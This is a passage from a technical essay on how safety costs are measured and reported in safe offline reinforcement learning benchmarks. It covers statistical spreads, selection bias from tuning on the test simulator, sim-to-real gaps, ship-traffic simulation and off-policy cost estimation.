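CDT looks more than ten times as consistent as the other two. The captions don't define the ±, but if it is a standard deviation, the CAPS figure of 1.42 must come from more than three numbers. Costs are never negative, so the standard deviation of n costs with mean m is at most m√n, which occurs when one cost accounts for the entire total. For three seed averages with a mean of 0.58, that maximum is 1.00.

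The ± for CAPS and CCAC almost certainly describes variation across individual episodes. Each result covers three seeds at three cost limits. If the ± were the standard deviation of those nine average costs, it couldn't exceed three times their mean, because costs can't be negative. But CAPS has a cost of 0.59 ± 2.07 on CarButton2 and CCAC has 1.42 ± 5.37 on PointPush1, both above that maximum.

CDT's mean costs, such as 1.68 on PointButton1 and 1.58 on CarButton2, match those that Liu and colleagues published, so Brahmanage and Kumar appear to have reused older results instead of running CDT again. CDT's spread of 0.13 on PointButton1 is far more plausibly between seed averages than between episodes, because such a small spread between episodes would mean that the robot incurred close to 1.7 times the permitted cost in practically every random layout, at all three limits. If so, CDT's standard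 error is 0.13/√3, or about 0.08. CAPS has a spread of 1.42 over 180 episodes, which gives a standard error of about 0.11 if the episodes are treated as independent. The two estimates are then almost equally precise, although the printed spreads differ by a factor of eleven.

Even CDT's column doesn't use one unit throughout. On Walker2dVelocity its cost is 0.06 ± 0.34, which would take at least 27 separate values. COptiDICE's figures, which Brahmanage and Kumar also took from DSRL, show yet another pattern. On the four Safety-Gymnasium Circle tasks, its ± is always about 0.53 times its mean:

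| Task | COptiDICE's cost | Spread divided by mean |
|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 5.51 ± 2.93 | 0.53 |
| PointCircle2 | 8.61 ± 4.62 | 0.54 |
| CarCircle1 | 5.72 ± 3.04 | 0.53 |
| CarCircle2 | 7.99 ± 4.23 | 0.53 |

Dividing one fixed cost return by the limits 20, 40 and 80 produces three numbers whose standard deviation is 0.53 times their mean. So the ± in these rows seems to reflect mainly the choice of limits, and it would stay the same if Liu and colleagues had run a million episodes. COptiDICE's behavior on these tasks also seems to have barely responded to the limit it was given.

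If BCRL's ± describes its 180 episodes, it also allows a rough check on the claim that BCRL is safe on all 38 tasks. Treating the episodes as independent, the upper end of the 95% interval lies above 1 on five tasks:

| Task | BCRL's cost | Upper end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| PointButton1 | 0.79 ± 2.10 | 1.10 |
| CarRun | 0.98 ± 0.72 | 1.09 |
| SwimmerVelocity | 0.99 ± 0.37 | 1.04 |
| PointButton2 | 0.81 ± 1.36 | 1.01 |
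| BallCircle | 0.97 ± 0.27 | 1.01 |

BCRL may well be safe on these tasks too, but the test doesn't show that it is. Assuming independence is also generous here, because all 180 episodes on a task come from three trained networks, each used at all three limits, so one bad network affects the scores at every limit. For the other 33 tasks, the calculation shows only that noise between episodes is too small to change the verdict. Variation between seeds might still change it, but readers can't check this without the individual seed averages.

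### Interquartile means and bootstrap intervals

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) proposed tools for comparing algorithms trained only a few times. One is the interquartile mean. To compute it, researchers pool the scores of all training runs on all tasks, drop the lowest and highest quarters, and average the rest. A single task with an enormous score then can't dominate the result, and the estimate is steadier than the median because it uses half the data.

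Dropping the highest and lowest quarters of scores is sensible for reward, where an extreme score on one task is weak evidence about the algorithm in general. For cost, the highest quarter contains the runs that a safety test is supposed to find. In Brahmanage and Kumar's results for the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, CCAC has an average cost of 1.07, which counts as unsafe, mostly because of a cost of 4.36 on DroneRun. Dropping the two highest and two lowest task averages leaves a mean of 0.71, which is well under the limit of 1 even though CCAC still incurs more than four times the permitted cost on DroneRun.

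Trimming episodes would be worse. In the invented test with 18 costly episodes out of 60, dropping the top and bottom 15 leaves 27 clean episodes and 3 costly ones, so the mean falls from 0.9 to 0.3. The constraint limits expected cost, which includes the worst episodes in proportion to their frequency, and a trimmed mean does not estimate that quantity. An interquartile mean below 1 is therefore no evidence that a policy satisfies the constraint.

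The other tool is the stratified bootstrap. For each task, it draws as many runs as the researcher trained, with replacement, so some runs can repeat and others be left out. It then recalculates the average over all tasks. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95 percent of these averages form the interval. The method works for an ordinary mean as well as a trimmed one, so researchers can use it for cost without discarding any runs. It treats the training run as the unit of sampling, so a benchmark with 38 tasks and three seeds per task has 114 runs to draw from.

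On a single task with three seeds, the bootstrap interval is too narrow because the method can't account for a seed worse than the three observed. If the seeds' average costs are 0.60, 0.75 and 1.35, no resample can have a mean above 1.35. The 95% bootstrap interval is 0.60 to 1.35, compared with 0 to 1.89 from the t distribution. If no episode contains a violation, every resample has a cost of zero and the interval has zero width.

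Resampling the same trained policies more times doesn't reduce the sampling error from having trained only a few. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) simulated choosing a policy 500 times, each time from 8 policies drawn from a pool of 20. The 500 simulations make the calculation smoother, but the results still depend on the same 20 trained policies. The paper's 95% intervals are for reward only.

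### An upper bound on cost

For a safety claim, only error in one direction is dangerous, so a one-sided bound is enough. With S seeds, mean cost C̄ and standard deviation s between the seed averages, the 95% upper bound is

$$U=\bar C+t_{0.95,\,S-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt S}$$

where t is 2.92 for three seeds and 1.83 for ten. In the invented test, U is 1.57. Researchers could call a method safe at a given limit if U is at most 1, unsafe if the matching lower bound is above 1, and undecided otherwise. Under this rule, a method with a mean cost of 0.5 and the same spread between seeds would be undecided with three seeds, at 1.17, but safe with ten, at 0.73. The formula assumes roughly bell-shaped seed averages, which rare disasters can violate, so the count of violating episodes and its own upper bound should appear next to it.

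Many published methods would move from "safe" to "undecided", which developers may dislike. But they would have a reason to train more seeds and leave a margin below the limit, whereas under the current rule 0.99 from three seeds counts as a full success. The time needed for more seeds varies a lot by method. Brahmanage and Kumar report that BCRL trains and finishes its tests within a few minutes on one graphics card, against two to three hours for the methods they compared it with, though they call the comparison approximate. At that speed, training and testing thirty seeds of BCRL on one task would take roughly as long as a single run of a slower method.

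A results file with one row per test episode, giving the seed, the limit, the reward return and the cost return, would let readers calculate any of these figures. Jackson and colleagues already use such records in their procedure, keeping every episode's return for each policy. They object that researchers who tune offline agents usually assume they know each policy's expected return almost exactly, when a real trial yields one noisy episode at a time. Readers could also use the file to determine what a ± on a cost figure means. If researchers tested every policy on the same random layouts, readers could compare policies layout by layout, and no method would look safer just because it was tested on easier layouts.

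## Tuning and choosing policies on the test simulator

An offline method learns without using the simulator, but its developers often run policies there to choose *hyperparameters*, which are settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate or the penalty for departing from the data. They also use these runs to decide how long to train and which saved copy of the policy, or *checkpoint*, to report. If developers train with ten learning rates, run all ten policies in the simulator and publish the best, the result depends on information that the dataset didn't contain. Jackson and colleagues find that many papers on offline learning implicitly report results chosen this way, often without disclosing how many policies the developers tried.

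A hospital that copied the procedure would have to try ten treatment policies on patients, including those that turn out to be dangerous, which offline learning was meant to avoid.

LSPC, for example, has a setting that controls how far the policy may move from the center of a learned space of low-cost actions. A wider range brings more reward and more cost. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports a default range of 0.25, but 0.6 on seven of the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks "to enhance performance against baselines". The paper justifies this on the grounds that the method kept costs well under control, which its developers presumably knew from test scores. They acknowledge that choosing the range is a key limitation. A user with a cost limit of 10 and no simulator would have little guidance on whether to pick 0.25 or 0.6.

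### Final and best checkpoints

Researchers often test a policy at regular intervals during training to plot its progress. If they test it twenty times, they have twenty checkpoints to choose from in a single training run. DSRL's protocol avoids this choice by scoring the policy at the end of training. This works only if researchers fix the length of training in advance, because stopping once the cost drops below the limit also means choosing a checkpoint by its test score.

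The best checkpoint may really be better than the last one, since policies can improve and then deteriorate during training. But an operator with only recorded data can't tell which checkpoint is best without running them. Although the best score belongs to a policy that training produced, an operator who follows the published recipe would get the final checkpoint's score.

### The best of twenty unsafe policies

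Suppose that twenty policies all have a true normalized cost of 1.2, so every one of them breaks the limit. Researchers measure each with a standard error of 0.18, about what 60 episodes gave in the earlier example. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, a single policy looks safe with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1-1.2}{0.18}\right)\approx 0.13$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance that at least one of the twenty looks safe is

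$$1-(1-0.13)^{20}\approx 0.94$$

The lowest of twenty normal readings lies on average 1.87 standard errors below the mean, which is 1.2 − 1.87 × 0.18, or about 0.86. A paper reporting this policy would list it as comfortably safe. This is *selection bias*, which arises because the policy with the lowest reading is usually one whose cost was underestimated.

| Policies tried | Chance that at least one looks safe | Expected lowest reading |
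|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 1.20 |
| 5 | 51% | 0.99 |
| 10 | 76% | 0.92 |
| 20 | 94% | 0.86 |
| 50 | 99.9% | 0.80 |

Checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so twenty of them would produce a smaller bias than twenty independent policies.

A researcher might instead discard every policy that looks unsafe and choose the one with the highest reward among the rest, but this doesn't remove the bias. If reward is unrelated to the errors in measuring cost, the chosen policy's measured cost averages 0.91, while its true cost is still 1.2.

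The rule can do more damage when some policies are safe. Suppose that ten of the twenty have a true cost of 0.8 and a reward of 0.5, while the other ten have a true cost of 1.2 and a reward of 0.7. If any of the second ten has a measured cost below 1, the researcher picks an unsafe policy because its reward is higher. This happens in 76 percent of searches.

Testing the chosen policy again in new episodes removes the bias. The new measurement error is independent of the error that affected the choice, so the new estimate averages 1.2. With 60 new episodes, the policy passes only 13 percent of the time. With 750, the standard error is about 0.05 and the policy almost never passes. However, the researcher has to accept the result. A researcher who responds to a failure by testing the runner-up, and then the next policy, is using the new episodes to choose a policy.

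Evaluating a finished policy on new episodes corrects the score of that policy only. A claim about the training method also requires new training seeds, because the chosen policy may have come from a lucky training run. The researcher can keep the chosen settings, train again with seeds that weren't used in the search, and report the scores of the resulting policies.

The search would also be unsafe outside a simulator. With a cost limit of 10, a normalized cost of 1.2 means 12 unsafe steps per episode. At that rate, testing 20 policies for 60 episodes each would produce 14,400 unsafe steps before anyone had chosen a policy.

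### Choosing with recorded data

One alternative is to choose hyperparameters from the recorded data as well. Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) tested whether this works in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. For each of their simulated control tasks, they trained 256 policies with different hyperparameters. They estimated each policy's value from the recorded data, then ran the policy for 100 episodes to measure how well it actually performed.

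The simplest estimate was the average value that each method's critic, learned during training, assigned to the starting states. Nearly all of these estimates were too high. The error was largest for D4PG, which maximizes the critic's estimate without staying near the data. In some simulated humanoid tasks, D4PG's policy had the highest estimated value but performed worst. Errors were smallest for behavior cloning and intermediate for CRR, which imitates recorded actions but favors those with high estimated value.

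Paine and colleagues got better results by training a new critic for each finished policy, a procedure called fitted Q evaluation. With that critic and algorithms that stay close to the data, they could rank policies reliably and choose one close to the best in the set. They find this encouraging because their tasks included camera images and robots with many joints. However, the ranking's reliability depends on the algorithm, and the new critic has its own settings, which someone must choose without the simulator.

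They point out that selection requires less accuracy than evaluation does, because an error shared by every estimate leaves the ranking unchanged.

### The online evaluation budget

Many operators could try a few policies before deploying one. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2022), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, call the number of policies an operator can try the *online evaluation budget*, B. This number depends on the application. A company with a spare robot and a padded room may be able to try thirty policies, while a hospital may be able to try only one.

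One reanalysis of published results for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, estimated how well the best of B randomly drawn policies would perform on average if all B were run. CQL is an offline method that lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar actions, and PLAS chooses among actions generated to resemble the recorded ones.

| Method | Settings tried | B = 1 | B = 3 | B = 4 | B = 8 | B = 15 | B = 30 |
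|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 3 | 1,794 | 2,179 | – | – | – | – |
| CQL | 30 | 1,773 | 2,072 | 2,161 | 2,391 | 2,603 | 2,832 |
| PLAS | 15 | 1,475 | 1,996 | 2,096 | 2,316 | 2,507 | – |

CQL's best score of 2,832 is the highest from thirty settings, while behavior cloning's best of 2,179 is the highest from three. A conventional result table would give the best score in each row and show CQL far ahead. An operator who could try three policies would get a higher best score on average with behavior cloning than with CQL, and four tries with CQL would still give a slightly lower one.

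The same pattern appeared in other robot tasks, and behavior cloning was also competitive at small budgets in simulations of finance, energy management and industrial control. For those tests, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov used searches of the same size for all three methods.

Plotting these curves needs no training beyond the original search. If a researcher has run N policies and sorted their scores from lowest (V₁) to highest (V_N), the expected best of B random draws, with repeats allowed, is

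$$\hat\theta_B=\sum_{i=1}^{N}V_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^{B}-\left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^{B}\right]$$

With three policies scoring 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the result is 0.50 for one draw and 0.66 for two. The formula treats each score as exact and assumes that whoever runs B policies can recognize the best one, which takes many episodes per policy if the results are noisy.

### One episode at a time

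Jackson and colleagues drop that assumption and count the budget in episodes. They first train policies with settings drawn at random from a range fixed in advance, and record many episodes of each. They then simulate a search over eight of these policies with a bandit algorithm, which divides a limited number of tries among options with unknown payoffs. Each try reveals the reward from one episode, and the algorithm favors policies that have done well so far or that it has seldom tried. After every try, they note which policy the algorithm ranks highest and look up that policy's true average reward.

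They applied the procedure to ten algorithms on nine datasets, and no algorithm did well on all nine. ReBRAC and IQL were the strongest overall, with ReBRAC leading at some budget on five datasets and IQL on four. Three methods that learn a model of the environment did poorly outside the walking and running tasks, the kind their developers had originally tested them on. On the other tasks, none of the three beat behavior cloning at any budget.

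Some curves dipped, meaning that more trials led to a worse choice. The researchers traced one dip to what they call *distractor policies*. ReBRAC's policies for Hopper included a group with a mediocre average but a higher maximum than the consistently better policies. When each policy has had only one episode, a lucky run can put a distractor in the lead, and this becomes more likely as the search tries more policies.

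Jackson and colleagues also want an offline method to be defined as an algorithm plus a fixed range for each hyperparameter, with the same ranges for every dataset. Otherwise, a researcher can give a method new settings for each task and in effect compare several methods under one name. BCRL's cost expectile appears to be 0.3 in Safety-Gymnasium and 0.2 in Bullet-Safety-Gym, which would satisfy this definition only if the search on each task covered both values.

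### Adding cost to the search

The three studies measure reward only. With a cost limit, a correct ranking is not enough. Suppose five policies have true cost returns of 6, 9, 12, 15 and 20, the limit is 10, and an estimate from the records is 5 too low for each. The estimates, 1, 4, 7, 10 and 15, rank the policies correctly, but four policies appear to satisfy the limit when only two do. If reward rises with cost, the operator will choose the policy with a true cost of 15.

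A larger budget can also do harm when the search is for a safe policy and the scores are noisy. If all the candidates are unsafe, the right decision is to install none of them, but each additional candidate raises the chance that one passes by luck. In a search for reward with exact scores, by contrast, trying another policy can't make the final choice worse.

For cost, a distractor can be a policy whose violations are rare but enormous, like the earlier example with a cost return of 1,000 in 2 percent of episodes and 0 in the rest. Suppose the limit is 10 and the only other candidate is a safe policy with a cost return of 5 in every episode. If each policy is run for 20 episodes, the dangerous one shows no cost in 67 percent of searches, and in those searches, choosing the policy with the lower average cost selects the dangerous one.

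Trials can cause harm, so counting policies or episodes doesn't fully measure the budget. A bandit algorithm that maximizes reward will keep running the policies with the highest reward, and in many DSRL tasks those are the ones with the most violations. Researchers could extend Jackson and colleagues' procedure by recording the cost of every episode next to its reward. For each budget, they would report the true reward and true cost of the chosen policy, and the total cost incurred while choosing it. An operator could see, for example, that one method needs 200 unsafe steps to find a policy within the cost limit and another needs 5,000.

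### The LSPC rerun

Two papers disagree sharply about whether LSPC is safe, and the choice of checkpoint may be one reason. Brahmanage and Kumar reran LSPC and labeled the results "LSPC-Final (Our-Run)". In a separate comparison, they used LSPC's best policy to address a discrepancy. The table below compares the reward and cost from their rerun with those reported in the LSPC paper. For Safety-Gymnasium, it covers only the 11 tasks that both papers include.

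| Tasks | LSPC paper | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive (9) | 0.72 / 0.29 | 0.74 / 1.24 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym (8) | 0.54 / 0.20 | 0.60 / 1.01 |
| Safety-Gymnasium (same 11) | 0.40 / 0.27 | 0.36 / 0.66 |

LSPC stays within the cost limit on all 28 tasks in its own paper, but exceeds it on 13 of them in the rerun. Its average cost in the rerun is 1.10 over all 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, but much of that comes from tasks the LSPC paper left out, including four Circle tasks with costs between 1.86 and 4.18.

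Different limits probably don't explain the gap. Both papers follow DSRL's evaluation with three limits and reuse its published CDT scores. The LSPC paper also describes its method as independent of the limit, although Brahmanage and Kumar group it with methods that adapt to different limits.

Picking the best checkpoint could explain part of the gap. The LSPC paper plots reward and cost throughout training on two tasks, so its developers could have used those scores to choose checkpoints there. But the printed training algorithm uses only recorded data and returns the networks after the last update. Luck in measurement alone would be too small to explain the gap. Picking the luckiest of twenty equal policies lowered the cost by 0.34 in the earlier example, while the MetaDrive gap is 0.95, averaged over nine tasks. For selection to have an effect that large, the checkpoints would have to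 behave quite differently. On HopperVelocity, the LSPC paper reports a reward of 0.69 with no cost, while the rerun got 0.21 with a cost of 1.25. A looser safety setting in the rerun would normally raise reward along with cost, so unstable training or a difference in code seems more likely there.

The settings may have differed as well. When training the part of the model that generates safe actions for MetaDrive, LSPC's developers gave zero weight to recorded steps with an estimated cost above 0.02. A rerun without that rule could easily produce less safe driving.

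The FOCAL paper gives a third set of scores for LSPC. On MetaDrive, it lists a cost of 1.22 at a limit of 5, or about 6 unsafe steps per episode. If LSPC's policies ignore the limit, converting the other two papers' scores with the harmonic mean gives about 5 steps in the LSPC paper and 21 in the rerun. In Bullet-Safety-Gym, the figures are about 2 steps in the FOCAL paper, 3 in the LSPC paper and 17 in the rerun. The FOCAL paper's costs are much closer to those in the LSPC paper than to those in the rerun, though its LSPC policies also earned less reward.

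The rerun is good evidence that LSPC's safety is hard to reproduce, but weak evidence that checkpoint selection is the cause. Scoring each training run's final and best checkpoints on new episodes would show how much checkpoint selection matters.

### A defense of simulator tuning

There is a reasonable case for tuning on the simulator, as Liu and colleagues openly did with DSRL's methods. An algorithm with badly chosen settings can lose a benchmark comparison for reasons unrelated to its central idea. Tuning every method shows what each can achieve, which helps researchers decide which ideas to develop. Choosing settings offline would add a second source of error, since a method might lose only because the selection procedure suited it poorly. If every method gets the same number of trials and the paper states that number, readers know what kind of comparison it is.

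## What simulated scores say about use outside the simulator

Even with equal tuning and thousands of test episodes, a simulated score measures only how a policy behaves in an environment that programmers wrote. An operator could install the tested policy on a real machine, or use the same method to train a new policy on the operator's own records, which is the purpose of offline learning. In the second case, the published safety cost was measured on a different policy trained on different data, so it gives only a rough idea of how well the method tends to work. In both cases, someone still has to estimate the installed policy's safety cost before the policy is used where it could hurt people.

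### Conditions that stay the same in the benchmark

DSRL tests agents in the same simulator that produced the task's training data, so the physics, the mix of starting positions, the sensors and the cost rule are the same in training and testing. Liu and colleagues list robustness to "unseen samples upon deployment" among the qualities of a good method, but their filters change only the training data, not the test environment.

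A change in any of these conditions can alter the cost a great deal and the reward hardly at all. Take the car that earns 1 point per meter:

- *Dynamics.* On a dry road, a car at 15 meters per second that brakes at 7.5 m/s² stops within 15 meters. On a wet road it may manage only 5 m/s² and need 22.5 meters. A policy that learned to stop 2 meters short of the forbidden zone now ends up 5.5 meters inside it, with slightly more reward than before.
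- *Starting states.* Suppose easy routes bring a reward of 250 at no cost and hard routes bring 200 at a cost of 100. If the share of hard routes rises from 10 to 20 percent, the average reward falls from 245 to 240, while the average cost doubles from 10 to 20.
- *Sensors.* A camera image that arrives 0.2 seconds late is 3 meters out of date at this speed. That makes little difference on an empty straight and a large one beside the zone.
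- *Cost rule.* The simulator may count only collisions, while a city also objects to cars that pass cyclists at half a meter. The policy drives exactly as before and earns the same reward, but it may be far over the limit under the city's rule.

A policy can also look safer when conditions differ from those in the simulator. A robot with weaker motors than the simulated one may reach fewer goals and enter fewer hazards.

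### Policies that met the limit only in simulation

As, Qu and colleagues (2025) report the most direct measurements in *SPiDR*. They trained policies entirely in simulation and then ran them on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. They mainly compared their method with domain randomization, a common technique that varies physical properties such as mass during training so that a policy can't rely on one exact value. Policies trained with domain randomization met the cost limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both machines.

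Reward gave little indication that a policy was unsafe. On the four-legged robot, where the cost was 1 for each step with a joint near the end of its range, reward fell by a similar amount for the unsafe policies and the researchers' own safe ones. On the race car, however, the unsafe policies received less reward because they often overshot the target. Each policy had only five trials on the car and ten on the robot.

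A bound in the same paper shows how small modeling errors can add up:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}[C_{\xi}(\pi)]+\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[D]$$

The first term on the right is the policy's discounted cost averaged over the simulated versions ξ. D is the distance between the simulated and real distributions of next states, averaged over the situations the policy meets in simulation. L_C is the most that expected future cost can change per unit of change in the state. If γ = 0.99, L_C = 10 and D = 0.001, the bound allows an extra discounted cost of 0.99. A cost limit of 10 over 1,000 steps is only about 1 after discounting, so this gap could use up the whole allowance. This is a worst case, and the real difference may be much smaller. But L_C can be large near a boundary, where a shift of one centimeter turns a cost of 0 into 1.

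SPiDR responds by making training more pessimistic. At each step, several versions of the simulator predict the next state, and a penalty proportional to their disagreement is added to the safety cost. The resulting policies stayed within the cost limit on both machines. The researchers recommend starting with a large penalty on the real machine and lowering it until the cost approaches the limit, so the final balance between reward and safety still depends on real trials.

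Simulators that all lack the same physical effect may agree with each other and still be wrong. The researchers tested such a case by training a car with a simplified model and evaluating it in a simulator with tire forces and detailed motor behavior. SPiDR was the only method that stayed within the limit, which is encouraging, but this was a single task. Ordinary randomization exceeded the limit in each of six simulated transfers, including one on PointGoal2, a task that DSRL also uses. For the race car, widening the range of throttle settings in training from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 didn't help.

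*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) reports a similar weakness within simulation. Most of the comparison methods failed to balance return and cost rate consistently when physical parameters fell outside the training range.

A simulator can also produce a policy that is too cautious. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) starts with a cautious policy from the simulator and continues training it on the real machine. In its hardware test, reward roughly doubled while the cost stayed within the limit throughout, so the original policy was getting only about half the reward the machine could safely achieve.

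In all these experiments, the agents learned in a simulator or started from one, and most of the experiments used no recorded data. An offline policy trained on a real car's records would at least have learned from the behavior of real tires. DSRL's policies learned from simulated records, so they would face the same gap between simulation and reality if an operator used them outside the simulator.

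### Ships that never give way

Brahmanage and Kumar's shipping test is only partly simulated, because real captains produced its data. It uses the simulator from *ShipNaviSim* (Pham, Brahmanage and Kumar, 2025), which is built from two years of position reports broadcast by ships in the Singapore Strait. The data contain about 125,000 trips by tankers and cargo ships, with one entry every 10 seconds. A simulated ship earns 100 points for coming within 200 meters of its goal. It incurs a cost of 1 for each step that brings it within 555 meters of another vessel, which navigators consider close quarters. The test covers the most congested fifth of the scenarios.

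CCAC, the method whose ships never reached a goal, had the lowest safety cost. Its ships spent 11 percent of their time steps at close quarters, compared with 26 percent for BCRL and 30 percent for the recorded experts.

CCAC's average speed of 21 meters per second is about 42 knots, far faster than a loaded tanker can go. The simulator allows it because each action is a change in position and heading over the next 10 seconds. The spread in speed between seeds was 0.0, which suggests that the ships were running at the simulator's maximum speed. Their low safety cost is therefore partly due to moving in a way that a real loaded tanker could not.

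The cost measure also favors ships that leave, because it is the share of time steps spent at close quarters. A ship with 30 close-quarters steps in a trip of 100 has a rate of 0.30. If it then spends another 100 steps in empty water, the rate drops to 0.15, although it passed just as close to just as many vessels. Brahmanage and Kumar describe the rate as a coarse indicator of traffic density and potential risk, and note that a close-quarters step doesn't mean a collision was imminent.

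They call BCRL's reduction from 30 to 26 percent meaningful. The published spread is 3 percentage points over three seeds. If that is a standard deviation between seeds, the 95% interval runs from about 19 to 33 percent, which includes the experts' rate. BCRL's ships also failed to arrive in 12 percent of episodes, and any that strayed into quieter water would have lowered the average.

The behavior of the other ships matters even more. They replay their recorded paths, whatever the controlled ship does. A real captain who saw a tanker approaching might slow down or turn, so the simulated safety cost of a bold route could be too high. It could also be too low if a recorded vessel turned aside to let the original ship pass. The vessel turns aside again in the replay for any policy that takes the same route, but a real captain might not give way to a ship that behaves strangely.

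Replayed traffic is most believable when the controlled ship stays close to the original track. BCRL had the lowest published displacement error, at 52 meters, compared with 371 meters for CCAC. But the printed formula divides the square root of the summed squared distances by the number of steps, which for a 100-step trip gives a tenth of the root-mean-square distance. If the figures follow the formula and trips lasted about 100 steps, BCRL's ships were typically about 500 meters from the expert's position, nearly the close-quarters distance, and CCAC's were almost 4 kilometers away. The replayed traffic would then be a poor guide to how other captains would respond to CCAC, and a doubtful one for BCRL.

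Realistic movement is hard to achieve even in a simulator built on real tracks. *How to Train Your Ship Traffic Model* (Van den Broek, 2026) tested ShipNaviSim and extensions of it on traffic in the Houston Ship Channel. The simulated ships headed for their goals along plausible routes, but their movements didn't consistently match the recorded distributions. *JaxNaviSim* (2026), a larger successor for Singapore, uses about 141 million position reports from more than 30,000 vessels. Learned models still steer through recorded traffic in it, but it reports collision rates, which are closer to the harm people care about than time spent within 555 meters. Those rates were 1 to 3 percent with an added safety method.

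### Reweighting recorded episodes

Real records avoid the problem of a faulty simulator, but other policies produced them. Off-policy evaluation tries to calculate what the new policy would have cost in the same world. The oldest approach, importance sampling, gives each recorded episode a weight according to how much more likely it would be under the new policy π than under the behavior policy β:

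$$\hat C=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)}{\beta(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)}\right)C(\tau_i)$$

Suppose a route has two bends. At each one, the driver either cuts through the forbidden zone, for a cost of 1 and a reward of 3, or goes round, for no cost and a reward of 2. The recorded drivers cut 10 percent of the time, and the new policy cuts 50 percent of the time. Its true expected cost is 1 and its true expected reward is 5. A typical set of 100 recorded drives gives these estimates:

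| Cuts in the drive | Recorded drives | Weight of each | Share of cost estimate | Share of reward estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 0.31 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 18 | 2.78 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 25 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 100 | | 1.0 | 5.0 |

Both estimates are exactly right, but a single drive accounts for half of the cost. In 37 percent of datasets this size, no drive has two cuts. The estimated cost is then typically about 0.5, and the reward estimate falls to about 3.5. A common correction, dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by N, raises the reward estimate to 4.7 (7 percent too low) but the cost estimate only to 0.67 (33 percent too low). The correction helps the cost estimate less because most of the cost comes from a few unusual drives, while nearly every drive contributes reward.

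Longer episodes make the weights far more uneven, because each weight is a product over all the steps. Suppose a driver makes 1,000 independent choices of this kind per episode, and the new policy cuts 12 percent of the time instead of 10. Although the two policies are almost identical, 1,000 recorded episodes then provide about as much information as 12 episodes of the new policy, by the usual measure of effective sample size. Each MetaDrive dataset contains 1,000 episodes.

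If the recorded drivers never cut, every drive has a safety cost of 0, so the estimate is also 0, with no spread to suggest an error. The only sign of error is that the weights average 0.25 when they should average 1. Importance sampling also requires the probabilities with which the old policy chose its actions. Human drivers don't record these, so an analyst has to estimate them.

### Fitted Q evaluation

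Fitted Q evaluation, which some researchers also use to choose hyperparameters from records, replaces the long products with a critic. It repeatedly adjusts an estimate of future cost toward

$$Q(s,a)\ \leftarrow\ c+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}[Q(s',a')]$$

and finally averages the estimate over the starting states and the policy's actions there. In the two-bend example without discounting, cutting at the second bend costs 1 and going round costs 0, so the new policy's expected cost from there is 0.5. At the first bend, the two choices cost 1.5 and 0.5, which gives an average of 1.0. The calculation needs some recorded cuts at each bend, but no drive with two.

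This works only if the state contains everything that affects later cost. If the first cut damages a tire and makes the car slide at the second bend, the records must include the tire's condition.

The policy stays fixed during the procedure, so the procedure doesn't search for actions whose cost the critic underestimates. But the policy may already favor such actions, because an earlier critic made the same error from the same records. When the drivers never cut at the second bend, the critic has to estimate the cost of doing so from other situations. If that estimate is 0, the estimated cost of the whole route is 0.5, half the true value.

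A network can miss rare costs that appear in the data and still have a low average error. Suppose one recorded step in 10,000 is a collision with a cost of 1. A network that predicts no immediate cost anywhere has a mean squared error of only 0.0001, yet a trip of 1,000 steps has nearly a 10 percent chance of a collision. Small errors also accumulate over time. With γ = 0.99, an underestimate of 0.01 at every step adds up to 1, again the whole discounted allowance for a limit of 10.

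### Upper bounds on cost

Because a single estimate can be badly wrong, a cautious operator would want an upper bound that holds with, say, 95 percent confidence. A simple one, based on Hoeffding's inequality, requires only that the weighted costs lie between 0 and some maximum b:

$$U=\hat C+b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2N}}$$

In the two-bend example, a drive with two cuts has a weighted cost of 25 × 2, so b is 50. With 100 drives and an estimate of 1.0, the bound is 7.1, although no drive can cost more than 2. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take about 375,000 recorded drives. If the operator could run the new policy directly, about 600 drives would be enough for the same margin.

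Capping the largest weights makes estimates steadier, and it can lower them but never raise them. That is harmless for a lower bound on reward but dangerous for cost, because an agent can then seem safer than it is.

Counting safe steps instead of unsafe ones works better. Each drive has 2 minus C safe bends. The drive with the enormous weight has none, so it drops out of the sum, and the largest weighted value is 2.78 instead of 50. The 100 drives then give a lower bound of 0.66 safe bends on average, and so an upper bound of 1.34 on the cost. The method also accounts for missing actions. If the drivers never cut, the bound on cost is 1.56, above the true value of 1, because any drive missing from the records counts as unsafe at every step. In long episodes the bound usually drifts toward the maximum possible cost and becomes useless, but this is still better than a false assurance of zero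 cost.

None of this helps much when accidents are rare. If 10,000 careful trips include two collisions, the 95% interval for the expected number of collisions runs from about 0.2 to 7.2, a thirtyfold range. That range covers only the drivers who made those trips, and evaluating a new policy that drives differently adds uncertainty from the weights or the critic.

### Offline cost estimates during training

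Some methods use these estimates during learning. In *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) alternate between training a policy offline to do well under the current penalty for cost and estimating that policy's cost from the data with fitted Q evaluation. If the estimate is over the limit, the penalty rises. The final policy is a mixture of those found along the way. They prove guarantees for both the reward and the constraints, but these depend on how well the data cover what the new policies do. Their driving experiments, with constraints on smooth driving and lane keeping, took place in a simulator.

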